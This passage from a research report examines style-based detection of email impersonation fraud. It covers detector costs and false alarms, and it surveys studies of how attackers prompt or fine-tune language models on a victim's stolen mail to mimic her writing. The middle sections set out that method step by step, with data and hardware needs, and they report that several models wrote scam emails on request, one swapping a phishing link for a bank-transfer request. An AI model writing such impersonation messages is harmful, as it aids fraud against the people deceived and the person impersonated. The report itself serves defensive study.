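Suppose that 1 in 20 impersonations that get through leads to a loss of $120,000, close to the average in the FBI's complaints for 2025. A missed impersonation then costs $6,000 on average. If a false alarm costs $6, A/M is 1/1,000, and the company should flag messages with a likelihood ratio above about 100. For the bell-curve check with an area of 0.99, the costs per million messages are:

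| Threshold | Genuine messages flagged | Impersonations caught | Cost of missed fraud | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 10,000 | 8.3 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of 100 | 1,165 | 6.0 | $24,200 | $7,000 | $31,200 |
| False alarm rate of 9 in a million | 9 | 1.6 | $50,500 | $50 | $50,500 |

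The 1% setting costs more than having no check. The cheapest setting flags about 1 genuine message in 900, and only about 1 in 200 of its alarms is real. That would be acceptable if people kept taking alarms seriously after so many false ones. If they ignored half of the alarms, the total cost would rise to about $49,000, almost as much as with the strictest threshold.

The best threshold also depends on how much a false alarm costs. At $60 instead of $6, the best threshold flags only about 90 genuine messages and catches about 3 of the 10 impersonations.

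### Delay, analysts' time and attention

A price of $6 for a false alarm might cover a few minutes of somebody's time, but it doesn't include the harm when a contract arrives after a deadline because a filter held it, or the awkwardness of asking a client to confirm her identity.

Stringhini and Thonnard think it acceptable for IdentityMailer to ask a sender for a confirmation code about once in 30 emails. At their figure of 33 emails a day, a user with 1,000 past messages would have to confirm her identity nearly three times a day, and a user with 8,000 about once every two days. In a company of 10,000 people, even the lower rate would mean about 5,700 confirmations a day, or 32 hours of staff time if each takes 20 seconds. In 2019, Ho and colleagues called IdentityMailer's false alarm rates "untenable". They are clearly right about alarms that an analyst must investigate. The rates are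 easier to defend when the sender can resolve the alarm herself, but few people would put up with three interruptions a day for long.

Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, designed their detector around how many alerts analysts have time to review, instead of a suspicion threshold. The security team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American research centre, told them it could easily handle ten alerts a day. The detector ranks events by suspicion and aims to report no more than that number. An event's score is the number of other events that it equals or exceeds in suspicion on every feature, so an email that is odd in only one respect ranks low. To work in real time, the detector compares each new event with the most suspicious ones of the past month.

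In about 370 million emails, the system caught 17 of 19 known attack campaigns, with a false alarm rate of about 0.004%. Three standard anomaly detection methods, given the same features and the same limit on alerts, each caught three or four. To catch 17, they would have had to raise between 91 and 2,455 alerts a day.

The detector considered only the roughly 2 million emails containing a link that somebody had clicked. It relied on how rarely staff visited the linked site, how familiar the sender was and where the sender had logged in, and did not use the text of the emails. The result therefore supports alert budgets but provides little evidence about style. A budget limits how many alerts need review, but a weak style score will still flag the wrong messages. With nine false alarms allowed per million messages, the bell-curve check still misses 84% of impersonations.

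The laboratory's staff also timed themselves as they reviewed 15,521 alerts. They dismissed over 98% in about two seconds each, because the subject, sender and link made an attack implausible, and spent about 30 seconds on each of the rest. At that pace, one analyst could clear a month of alerts in under 15 minutes. Style alarms would probably take longer. An email flagged only for its style may look ordinary to an analyst who does not know how the sender writes, and the analyst may have to phone the sender to ask whether they wrote it. The laboratory handles over 250,000 emails a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce over 2,500 alarms a day, which would take about 21 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

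There is less evidence on when people stop trusting alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments in computer security and drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that most people would stop trusting a detector by the time half of its alarms were false. He also repeated old security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to its mistakes.

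The experience at Berkeley suggests that a detector can be useful with a precision below 50%. The 15,521 alerts and the laboratory's incident records together yielded only 19 campaigns, roughly one for every 800 alerts, but the analysts still found attacks that nobody had noticed before. However, they were specialists labelling data for a study, and most alerts took them two seconds. An accounts clerk who has seen hundreds of mistaken warnings above her manager's emails may start to ignore them.

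The number of alarms seems to matter as well as the share that are real. Ho and colleagues' 2019 detector for links sent from hijacked accounts had a false alarm rate below 4 in a million, but only 23% of its alerts were real. Yet 82 of the 92 organisations received ten or fewer false alarms in four months, which hardly anyone would find burdensome. Cidon and colleagues aimed for a stricter target of one false alarm in a million emails and 95% precision, because they expected users to lose confidence otherwise. At that rate, a company with 10,000 employees who each receive 100 emails a day would get one false alarm a day.

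### Who gets flagged

False alarms are rarely spread evenly. In the 2019 study, three organisations accounted for more than 60% of them. That detector used links and recipients, so alarms based on writing style may follow a different pattern. In Stringhini and Thonnard's tests, users with 1,000 past emails and steady habits set off a false alarm once in 50 messages, about a quarter as often as the average user with that many past emails.

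If everyone has the same threshold, people whose writing varies more will set off more false alarms. Suppose one employee's style scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a colleague's have 1.5, and the check flags anything more than 3 above the average. If the scores follow bell curves, it flags 0.13% of the first employee's messages and 2.3% of the colleague's, about 17 times as many. The company can equalise the rates by raising the colleague's threshold to 4.5, but then the check will miss an imitation of the colleague that scores 4, which it would catch if the target were the first employee. An attacker who can choose between hijacked mailboxes is therefore more likely to escape detection by using the one whose owner's writing varies more.

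People who switch between a keyboard, a phone and dictation probably trigger more false alarms. Phone messages tend to be short, and dictation software may choose the punctuation. A profile can account for these differences if it includes enough examples of each, but someone who starts dictating after a wrist injury has no dictated messages to include.

A profile built from a second-language writer's own mail treats her usual mistakes as normal, so they should not set off alarms. A false alarm is more likely when a colleague has corrected an important letter and the mistakes disappear. For employees who write in two languages, IdentityMailer would need different measures of writing for each language other than English, because its current ones are specific to English.

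Separate profiles for assistants who write in an executive's name would prevent some false alarms, but an impostor could then choose which style to imitate.

### Checking only high-risk messages

The main reply to the base-rate argument is that a company can check only the messages that are more likely to be attacks. It can limit the check to mail sent in the names of a few executives, as Trend Micro does, or to messages that ask for money.

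Checking only messages that carry executives' names can raise the base rate. In a sample of attacks on 50 companies, Cidon and colleagues found that the attacker posed as the chief executive in 43% of cases and as another senior executive in 7%. Nearly half of the people impersonated had no executive, finance or personnel role. If executives' names appear on 10,000 of the million messages in the earlier example, including 5 of the 10 impersonations, the base rate among those 10,000 is 1 in 2,000, 50 times higher than before. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would catch 4 or 5 impersonations and flag about 100 genuine messages, for a precision of about 4%, while the other five impersonations would go unchecked.

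Checking only payment requests can help more. In a separate sample of 3,000 attacks, 47% asked for a bank transfer immediately. Another 12% opened with a question, such as whether the recipient was at her desk, and nearly always asked for money once she replied. Suppose that 2,000 of the million messages request a payment or a change of bank details, and that 5 of these are impersonations. The same check would flag about 20 genuine messages, and its precision would be 18%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, which is difficult but no longer unrealistic.

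These figures assume that the false alarm rate stays at 1% within the smaller group. It may not, because payment requests are often short and formulaic, and assistants write some of the executives' mail. A company would have to measure the rate on the messages it plans to check.

Selecting which messages to check can greatly raise the share that are attacks. In Cidon and colleagues' work on their detector, BEC-Guard, 11.7% of messages whose sender details suggested a false identity were attacks. But sender details don't reveal an attacker who uses the real mailbox, so the company must select messages by what they ask for. Checking only payment requests would miss most of what intruders send from hijacked accounts, because about 98% of the emails in the 2019 study relied on malicious links. That may be tolerable, since other software can examine links, which a plain request for money doesn't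 contain.

With only 2,000 payment requests, a company could also confirm every one by phone. Confirming only the requests that the style check flags would save about 1,975 calls but miss one impersonation in ten. If attackers imitated the sender well enough to cut the detection rate to 20%, the check would still flag 20 genuine requests but catch only one of the five fraudulent ones.

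## How an attacker uses a language model to copy a sender's style

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests of attackers who made little effort to sound like the sender. To imitate her style, an attacker needs samples of her writing and a way to turn them into new messages. He can show a language model a few samples, have software find her past messages on the same subject, train a model on her mail, or use a verifier's score to steer what the model writes. Each method takes more work than the one before, and all of them depend on which samples he can get.

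### What the attacker can read

An outsider can use only the target's published writing, emails she has sent him or posted to open mailing lists, and leaked mail. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, give two examples of leaks: the Sony Pictures hack, which exposed data from Hollywood executives and actors, and the Vice Society ransomware attacks, mostly on academic and government institutions. They suspect that researchers underestimate imitation because, unlike criminals, they must use properly licensed text.

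The writing samples an attacker finds often differ from the sender's current work email. Several people may have edited a published article, and leaked mail may be years old. A defender's profile built from last month's work email measures habits that may not appear in either.

After an account takeover, the attacker has the Sent folder and can see how the owner writes to the person he plans to deceive. Apart from messages she has deleted, he has at least as much of her writing as the defender does. The inbox also holds mail from her colleagues, so with the right software he could estimate which of her habits are unusual in the company, much as IdentityMailer does. He still doesn't know which verifier the company uses or where it has set the threshold, and he may lose access at any time.

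### A few samples in a prompt

The easiest method is to paste some of the target's messages into a chatbot and ask for a new one in the same style. Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested this in *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) on emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 authors. They gave each model five texts by an author and a summary of a sixth, and asked it to write the sixth in that author's style.

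On Enron email, a verifier attributed about 96% of the imitations written from samples to the author of the original message. It also accepted about 85% of those written without samples, probably because the imitation and the original covered the same content. In a stricter test, software picked the most likely authors from among 150 employees. Its top five included the imitated employee for about 60% of the imitations written from samples and 28% of those written without them. For genuine emails, the top five included the actual author about 80% of the time. Samples therefore help a good deal, but the imitations still match the sender's style less reliably than genuine emails do, and going from two samples to ten changed the results very little.

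Newer models do not yet seem able to copy an individual's style reliably. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their unusually consistent style. Each model saw three reviews of about 700 words and then wrote one about a different type of product. An imitation passed if its LUAR embedding was closer to the reviewer's own texts than the cutoff that best separated same-author pairs of texts from different-author pairs. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never. For most models, adding detailed guidance on style made little difference. Most of the models' reviews resembled one another more than they resembled the people they were meant to imitate.

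Gemini did best largely because it copied. About 700 of its sentences under each type of prompt exactly matched sentences in the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between one half of the reviewers' own texts and the other. It kept copying even when the prompt firmly told it not to. Gupta and Ishihara distinguish this from true imitation. The difference would matter in court, but an intruder has no reason to care about it. People often repeat themselves in email, so a fraudulent message made partly of the owner's real sentences would not look strange, and a filter that searched for reused sentences would flag much of the owner's routine mail.

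The models also imitated a reviewer more closely when that reviewer's samples were more alike. A sender who writes consistently may therefore be easier to copy, although a company can also set a stricter threshold for her.

Zeng and Nini, who tested GPT-4o, likewise found that prompted imitations did not get past established verifiers. Stronger models have appeared since January 2026, so these results may understate what prompting can do now.

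### Retrieving similar messages

An attacker with a whole archive can use retrieval, in which software finds the past messages closest in subject to the one he wants to write and adds them to the prompt. This can produce worse imitations than picking samples at random. When Wang and colleagues chose samples on the same topic as the target email, the share of Enron imitations that the verifier accepted fell from 95% to 81%, and the share with the right author in the top five fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that samples on a single topic show the model too little of the author's range.

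Retrieval is better at supplying facts than at copying style. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) found in *Panza* that an ordinary model given a user's related emails could include personal details but largely failed to match the user's style. For fraud, the details may matter more. A request that mentions the right supplier and last week's meeting is more likely to convince its reader, even if it fails a style check.

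### Fine-tuning on the target's mail

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of texts, changes how the model writes by default. The best evidence of what this requires comes from Panza, an email assistant that researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria designed to run on the user's own computer, so that users don't have to upload private mail. The researchers point out that the same method works on someone else's mail.

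Panza trains a language model to turn short instructions into emails in the user's style. A mailbox contains finished emails but not the instructions needed for training, so a language model reads each sent email and writes a short instruction that could have produced it. For one email, the instruction is to tell Cheryl that her proposal looks good and suggest talking tomorrow. The model is then trained to produce the original email from the instruction. After training, the user types a new instruction and the model writes the email. An attacker could use the same method to write any message, including a request for money.

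The researchers used nine mailboxes. Four belonged to Enron employees and held 464 to 742 emails each. Volunteers donated the other five, which held 150 to 669 each. The researchers trained the model on 80% of each mailbox and kept the rest for testing.

Fully retraining a model with 7 billion parameters takes more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, which no ordinary computer has. Panza adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so training fits on a single 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. A compressed version needs less than 15 gigabytes and runs on Google Colab, a free online service, with some loss of quality. Training usually takes under an hour. The finished model writes an average email in about six seconds on a MacBook Pro.

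#### How close the imitations come

The researchers measured style with MAUVE, a score that compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of genuine ones and approaches 1 as the two become alike. For five of the mailboxes, an untrained Llama model scored below 0.01, and the best training methods raised its score to between about 0.7 and 1. A model trained on one person's mail scored close to 0 against anyone else's, so it had learned more than the general style of office email. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also scored below 0.01 after reading two users' mail histories in its prompt, while Panza scored 0.96 and 0.93 for the same users. Access to the target's archive and an hour of training mattered more than model size for imitating email.

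A verifier may still detect imitations that have a MAUVE score near 1. One of the highest scores came from a mailbox of 166 emails, which left about 33 for testing, too few to reveal small differences in writing habits.

To test how many emails an imitator needs, the researchers trained models on between 25 and 150 emails from each of seven mailboxes. With 25 emails, the models reached about 90% of their best score for matching the wording of the real message and about 85% of their best MAUVE score. The wording score stopped improving at 75 to 100 emails, while MAUVE rose more slowly. The researchers conclude that 50 to 100 emails are enough for a convincing imitation. Stringhini and Thonnard estimate that an office worker sends 33 emails a day, which would produce that many in two or three days.

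The results for novels are less alarming. Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, fine-tuned a model on each of ten authors and used a classifier to identify which author it was imitating. The classifier was right 11% of the time when the model was trained on 4,000 tokens, barely better than a random guess, 44% with 28,000 tokens, and 88% with 80,000. When the model only had five excerpts in its prompt, the classifier was right 69% of the time. Judging by Panza's writing speed, 75 emails contain roughly 7,500 tokens.

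The two studies do not strictly conflict, because they used different models and measures, and office email is a narrower kind of writing than fiction. It is possible that 75 emails are enough to satisfy a colleague but not a verifier.

#### The human studies

In the first of three studies of Panza, six people trained models on their own mail and rated the results from 1 (useless) to 3 (ready to send, perhaps with minor changes). Each person rated replies to 16 standard instructions and 16 drawn from their own past mail. The average rating was 2.10 for an untrained model with retrieval and 2.65 for the better of the two trained versions.

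The second study tested whether people could recognise the person a model was trained to imitate. In each of three trials, four people who knew one another read emails written by four models: two trained on members of the group, one on an Enron employee, and one not trained on any particular person. For 24 instructions, they matched each email to its source. They correctly identified the models of people they knew about 64% of the time, with results ranging from 45% to 79%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of their errors came from confusing these two models with each other.

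The third study most closely resembles an attack. People read emails supposedly written by an acquaintance and marked the ones they found suspicious. They knew that a machine had written some of the emails.

| Source of the emails | Marked as suspicious |
|---|---|
| The acquaintance | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Model trained on 80% of the acquaintance's mail | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Model trained on 75 emails | 8 of 25 (32%) |
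| Untrained model | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The readers trusted the trained models nearly as often as the real person, but the sample is tiny, and a result of 8 in 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 54%. The paper also describes three pairs of volunteers but reports results for five authors. The imitations of one author did badly, and the reader marked all five emails from the model with the most training. The readers judged each email by its writing alone, without seeing the conversation around it. The study shows that an imitation made with few resources can fool people who know the sender, but it did not test whether one can fool software.

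An attacker can also fine-tune a model cheaply through a commercial service. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 well-known authors, at a median cost of $81 per author, including generating the text. Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human experts' imitations to those from a model that was only prompted. After fine-tuning, they judged the model's version closer to the author's style than the expert's about 74% of the time. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. However, the 30 authors had published whole books, and few email senders leave that much text behind.

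### Using a verifier's score as a guide

An attacker with his own verifier can use it to pick the best of many drafts. If each draft had a 2.5% chance of passing, as with Claude Opus in Gupta and Ishihara's test, 28 independent drafts would give him about an even chance of at least one success. Real drafts are less independent, because a trait of the model's writing that makes one draft fail will usually make the others fail too.

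An attacker can also use the verifier in training, rewarding the model more when its writing is closer to the target's. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024) tried this in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, using ordinary Reddit users with 16 posts each and LUAR's similarity score as the reward. On a scale where 0 means no movement towards the target's style and 1 means reaching it, fine-tuning alone scored 0.137, and the added training raised this to 0.165 at best. This gain is small, especially since the evaluation also used LUAR.

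More text and more computing power produced a much larger effect. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each of four novelists (Jane Austen, Mark Twain, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy), with a reward based mainly on a verifier's score. The work took four H100 data-centre processors. The models averaged 0.893, where 1 is the level reached by the closest quarter of genuine same-author pairs. Other models without this training, some far larger, scored between 0.27 and 0.66.

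The same verifier again set the reward and scored the results. A model trained this way may learn to exploit that verifier's weaknesses as well as copy the author's habits. The researchers warn of repeated patterns that earn high rewards, such as similar openings. An attacker rarely knows which verifier he faces, so it matters to him whether the imitations would also pass one of a different design. An intruder can at least build a profile from the same mail as the defender and test his drafts against it before sending them.

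### The argument that impersonation at scale is practical

Iofinova and colleagues, who all worked on Panza, argue that criminals can now imitate many specific people. Good models are free to download, and a graphics card that cost about $1,200 in 2025 can fine-tune one in a few hours. A fraudster could therefore write to each victim in the style of someone the victim knows. The model runs on his own machine, so no provider can see his prompts. Fine-tuning may also remove the model's safety training, even if he doesn't intend it to.

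They also found few safeguards in the models of the time. They gave five models four harmful requests, two for messages that would damage the supposed sender's relationships and two for scams. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku showed any real resistance. In one case it identified a phishing attempt but still wrote the email, replacing the suspicious link with a request for a bank transfer, which does nothing to prevent payment fraud.

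They answer four objections, including that phishing is already a problem and imitation does not make it worse. They reply that the effect needs more research, but that the threat is credible enough to act on now and that the person imitated becomes a second victim. This objection is the most relevant to style checks, and their reply does not settle it. Microsoft's invoice campaign did not imitate anyone's prose, and neither paper shows that matching a sender's style brings in more money. Attackers have little reason to copy style as long as few companies check it, but they would have more reason if the checks became common.

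Another objection is that cryptographic signatures are the proper remedy. Iofinova and colleagues agree that signatures are probably necessary, but note that people have been slow to adopt them and that someone with access to the victim's devices may be able to sign messages as her. An attacker who hijacks a mailbox can already send messages with valid DKIM signatures.

The remaining objections concern who should act. Some people say that every advance brings risks and that defences will follow, and others say that preventing misuse is not a scientist's job. The reply is that waiting leaves protection to chance, that nobody can recall a published model, and that researchers see the dangers first.

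The claim about cost is well supported. The claim about scale depends more on access to mail than on computing, because an attacker needs new writing samples for each sender. A criminal who hijacks one mailbox gets a good archive of its owner's writing and smaller archives for the people who write to her most often. A leak of a whole company's mail would give him archives for hundreds of people.

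### The limit on any style detector

If an imitation matched the sender's habits perfectly, no style check could detect it. A similar limit applies to imitations that are merely close. Let P be the probability distribution of the sender's genuine messages and Q the distribution of the imitations. Whatever its design, a check flags some set of messages, A. Its detection rate is Q(A), the probability that an imitation falls in that set, and its false alarm rate is P(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between these two rates that any set can produce:

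TV(P, Q) = max over A of [Q(A) − P(A)] = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It follows that:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the distance is 0.05 and the company allows only 9 false alarms per million genuine messages. The check can then catch at most about 5% of the imitations. If 10 messages in a million are imitations, it catches at most about one imitation in every two million messages. No possible rule can exceed this limit.

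Most checks would do worse. Suppose a check uses only greetings. The sender opens 60% of her messages with "Hi", 30% with "Hello" and 10% with no greeting, while the imitator's figures are 55%, 30% and 15%. The distance is 0.05, and the best rule is to flag every message without a greeting, which catches 15% of the imitations but also flags 10% of her own mail. A rule that never flags her mail catches nothing, because she uses all three openings herself. The check could catch 5% of the imitations without false alarms only if one in 20 of them contained something she never writes.

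These studies do not measure the distance for email directly, but the gap between any test's detection and false alarm rates gives an estimate of the minimum distance. Panza's readers flagged 28% of the emails from the best-trained models and 24% of the genuine ones, a gap of only 4 percentage points. A verifier may detect differences that readers miss, so the true distance could be far larger. It is clearly far larger for prompted models writing long reviews. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, GPT-5.2 never passed the cutoff and every pair of the chosen reviewers' own texts did, so the distance in that sample is close to 1.

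The limit applies only to the information a check uses. A message can match the owner's style closely and still go to someone she never writes to.

#### One message or many

The attacker can throw away every draft that looks odd and send the plainest one, so the message he sends need not be typical of what his model writes. A two-line invoice approval leaves him few of the sender's habits to get wrong, and plenty of genuine emails look just like it. One such message may be enough, since many attackers ask for a transfer straight away.

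A longer exchange helps the defender because small differences add up. For n independent messages, the limit on the gap between the two rates rises to:

1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ

If the total variation distance between the imitator's style and the sender's is 0.05 per message, the largest possible gap between a check's detection rate and its false-alarm rate is 40 percentage points after 10 messages and 64 after 20. A check can approach those figures only if the imitator occasionally makes an unmistakable slip. If every message is instead slightly off, and style scores follow bell curves of equal width, the largest possible gap is about 22 points after 20 messages and 47 after 100. These calculations treat messages as independent, so an imitator who makes the same mistake every time is harder to detect than they suggest.

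In a real conversation, the recipient also asks questions that the attacker did not plan for. The attacker may have to joke, apologise or argue in the account owner's voice with few samples of her doing so. A fraudster who is paid after his first message leaves linguists only two lines to compare, far less than the series of emails Jamie Starbuck wrote as his wife.

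## Experiments that test imitations against authorship verifiers

Tests of imitations against authorship verifiers have produced success rates from zero to over 96%. Only part of that range comes from the quality of the imitations. Much of the rest comes from how researchers set up their tests, especially the imitation's topic and how much evidence the verifier needed to reject it.

### Untrained people imitating a novelist

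People could fool software that analyzes writing style before language models existed. For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each writer supplied about 6,500 words of their own formal prose, read a 2,500-word extract from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, and then described their own day in the third person in McCarthy's style. They also wrote a passage trying to hide their own style. The task took about an hour and paid three dollars, plus a two-dollar bonus for following the guidelines. Of 100 submissions, 45 met the requirements.

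Three programs then tried to identify the author of each imitation, choosing between McCarthy and groups of 5 to 40 of the writers. A small neural network used nine simple measures, such as sentence length and readability. A second program used writers' word choices where many synonyms were available. A support vector machine used 557 features, a set much like IdentityMailer's. The programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy, though the support vector machine generally did so about half as often as the other two.

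The synonym program was far better than the neural network at identifying authors who wrote normally, but it misattributed imitations to McCarthy just as often.

The test was easier for the imitators than an email check would be. A verifier can reject a text outright, but these programs had to choose somebody from the list, so an imitation succeeded if it was closer to McCarthy than to anyone else, however unlike him it was. McCarthy's sample also came from a novel, while the other candidates' samples were essays, reports and professional letters. The programs might have attributed any third-person story to him, even one that imitated nobody, and the experiment included no such story for comparison. The 67% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many human imitations would get past a verifier, though it shows that amateurs can quickly change the habits these programs measured.

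### Small open models against a fan-fiction verifier

In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) replaced the amateurs with language models and the list of candidates with a verifier called BigBird, a neural network that scores how likely two texts are to share an author. They trained and tested it on fan fiction, cut to about 250 tokens per story, and picked the five most prolific authors as targets. Programs then rewrote other people's stories in each target's style, for about 500 pairs of texts per target. An attack succeeded if the verifier correctly rejected the pair before the rewriting and accepted it afterwards.

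One attacker, STRAP, paraphrases the target's stories into plain prose, then fine-tunes copies of GPT-2, an early and very small language model, to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. The trained model can then rewrite a paraphrase of somebody else's story in the target's style. The other attacker gives passages retrieved from the target's stories to Mistral-7B, a free model that runs on a good home computer. Mistral describes the style and then rewrites the other person's text to match.

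| Target | Stories available | STRAP | Mistral, all stories | Mistral, three stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 50% | 54% | 56% |
| B | 6 | 30% | 35% | 65% |
| C | 8 | 52% | 75% | 79% |
| D | 4 | 11% | 48% | 46% |
| E | 6 | 77% | 42% | 59% |
| Average | | 44% | 51% | 61% |

Alperin and colleagues give the highest rate as 78% in their summary but 79% in their results. Mixtral, a larger model from the same family as Mistral, averaged 55%. For four of the five targets, three stories worked better than the full set, so an attacker may need very little of the target's writing.

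The STRAP figures are the only ones here from a fine-tuned attacker, and they may contain a mistake. Alperin and colleagues also ran Mistral with a single story per target and reported success rates of 50%, 37%, 52%, 11% and 78%. Three of these match STRAP's figures exactly and a fourth is within one percentage point, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

The threshold also helped the attackers. Alperin and colleagues set it at 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, the point at which the verifier made both kinds of error equally often on untouched stories. If the verifier gave machine prose a middling score of 0.4 only because the prose was unfamiliar, that still counted as a successful impersonation. The threshold can't fully explain the attackers' success, because accuracy also fell at other thresholds. The samples of the target's writing probably made a difference too, since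 machine rewriting alone doesn't seem to pull a text towards a particular author. When Mistral paraphrased authors' own stories to disguise them, between 23% and 83% of the matching pairs stopped matching, depending on the prompt.

The verifier assessed only style, and some of the rewritten text would have alarmed a human reader. In the published example, STRAP's version repeats half a sentence and loses the original meaning, while Mistral's version turns a calm third-person narrative into first-person swearing.

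### Two opposite results on Enron email

Two studies gave language models samples of Enron employees' writing and asked for imitations. Wang and colleagues' verifiers accepted about 96% of the imitations, while Zeng and Nini's rejected most of theirs. Both teams used GPT-4o, so a difference between language models cannot explain the conflicting results.

#### Matching content instead of style

Wang and colleagues gave the model a summary of an employee's email, and their verifiers compared each imitation with that same email. About 85% of the imitations passed even when the model saw none of the employee's writing, which suggests they passed because they shared the email's content rather than because they copied the employee's style.

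The verifiers rejected most pairs of human emails by different authors, so they were not simply accepting nearly everything. Of the human-written pairs, 60% had different authors, and the verifiers judged 88.9% of all the pairs correctly. If every mistake was a wrongly accepted pair, they accepted 18.5% of the different-author pairs (11.1 divided by 60), and otherwise they accepted fewer. They accepted machine-written emails more than four times as often.

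The samples did have some effect, but a test that most unstyled emails pass leaves little room to measure imitation.

The same procedure gave very different results in other genres:

| Genre | Accepted without samples | Accepted with five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Enron emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blog posts | 8–10% | 17–21% |

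Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate structured, formal writing better than informal writing. That may be true, but it does not explain why the verifiers accept emails that models wrote without samples of the target's writing. If formal emails were all alike, the verifiers would also have accepted many pairs of emails by different employees.

The cause is more likely to be what the verifiers learned in training. An Enron employee writes mostly about his own job, so two emails on the same business probably have the same author. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their journalists, who each cover distinct topics. A blogger may write about a film one day and a family row the next, so a verifier trained on blogs has to rely less on subject matter and more on style. The study did not test this explanation directly, which would have required emails by two people about the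 same thing.

Wang and colleagues also built a profile of each author from hand-chosen features and checked how often a text was closer to its supposed author's profile than to other people's. In a smaller follow-up test, imitated blog posts were closer 83% of the time, about the same as genuine posts (82%). Yet the trained verifiers rejected four-fifths of the blog imitations, so an imitator can evidently match one description of a person's style and fail badly on another. For Enron email, the profile comparison gave 72% for imitations and 79% for genuine messages.

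#### The same text in everyone's style

For each of three genres (Enron emails, text messages and tweets), Zeng and Nini chose one text by someone who was not a target and asked GPT-4o to rewrite it in each target's style. The verifiers compared each rewrite with the target's known writing, which was about other subjects, so the imitations gained no advantage from shared content.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zeng and Nini |
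|---|---|---|
| Material for the imitation | Five emails by the target and a summary of a sixth | Samples of the target's writing and one text by someone else |
| Attacker's effort | One prompt | Four methods, from one sentence to several plans and drafts |
| Text used for comparison | The email behind the summary | Other writing by the target |
| Verifiers | Two neural networks trained on the same employees | Six established methods |
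| Topic masking | None | For three of the six verifiers |
| Threshold | The networks' own yes-or-no answer | Likelihood ratio of 1 |
| Result on Enron | About 96% accepted | Most rejected, but with weak evidence |

The simplest of the four methods was a one-sentence instruction, and none of the other three consistently beat it. In one, GPT-4o first wrote its own detailed instructions for imitating the target. Another told it to act as an expert mimic and gave it a checklist that included punctuation, rare words and typing errors. The most elaborate had GPT-4o propose three plans, vote for the best over five rounds, write five drafts and vote again.

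The verifiers included LambdaG, the impostors method, LUAR and STAR. Zeng and Nini added n-gram tracing, which counts the runs of nine characters that two texts share, and AdHominem, an older neural network. STAR rejected the imitations most confidently. AdHominem's scores were close to neutral, so they gave little indication of whether the target had written the texts. The verifiers were most confident in rejecting imitated tweets and least confident in rejecting imitated emails.

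Some of these rejections probably had little to do with the target's style. On Enron, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for genuine texts by other people. Since a rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of the genuine texts by other people (1 divided by 1.69). For n-gram tracing, whose rate was 40% higher for imitations, the maximum is 71%. LUAR therefore failed to reject at least 41% of the texts by other people but rejected imitations more often, so it was probably reacting to signs of machine writing, as Zeng and Nini suspect. LambdaG and the impostors method, which both worked on masked text, rejected slightly fewer imitations than texts by other people, so by those measures GPT-4o did move a little closer to its targets.

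Zeng and Nini's design had weaknesses of its own. All the imitations in a genre came from a single source text, so an unusual choice could have affected every result for that genre. Rewriting also makes the attacker's job harder, because some of the phrasing of the source text's author is likely to survive, whereas a fraudster would have the model write a new message from a short instruction. Zeng and Nini report average scores, not the share of imitations that each verifier accepted, but an attacker who needs one message to pass cares more about the best imitations than the average one.

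Zeng and Nini also set a lower threshold than a company could use. They counted a text as rejected if it was even slightly more probable that a different author would write it. In the earlier cost example, a company did best by flagging only messages at least 100 times as probable if an impostor wrote them. An imitation with a ratio of 3 would fail Zeng and Nini's test but pass that company's filter. This difference matters most for email, where the verifiers' evidence was weakest.

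Both results can therefore be right. A verifier that uses unmasked text may accept a message because its topic matches the owner's usual business, and an intruder can get that match by continuing one of the owner's conversations. When the verifier can't rely on topic, GPT-4o's prompted imitations usually fall short of the owner's style, but often not by enough to justify holding an email.

### The same imitations under an AI detector

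Wang and colleagues also ran their imitations through GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It classed 99.2% of the genuine Enron emails as human-written. The table shows the share of machine-written emails that it classed as human-written.

| Model | Without samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 14% |
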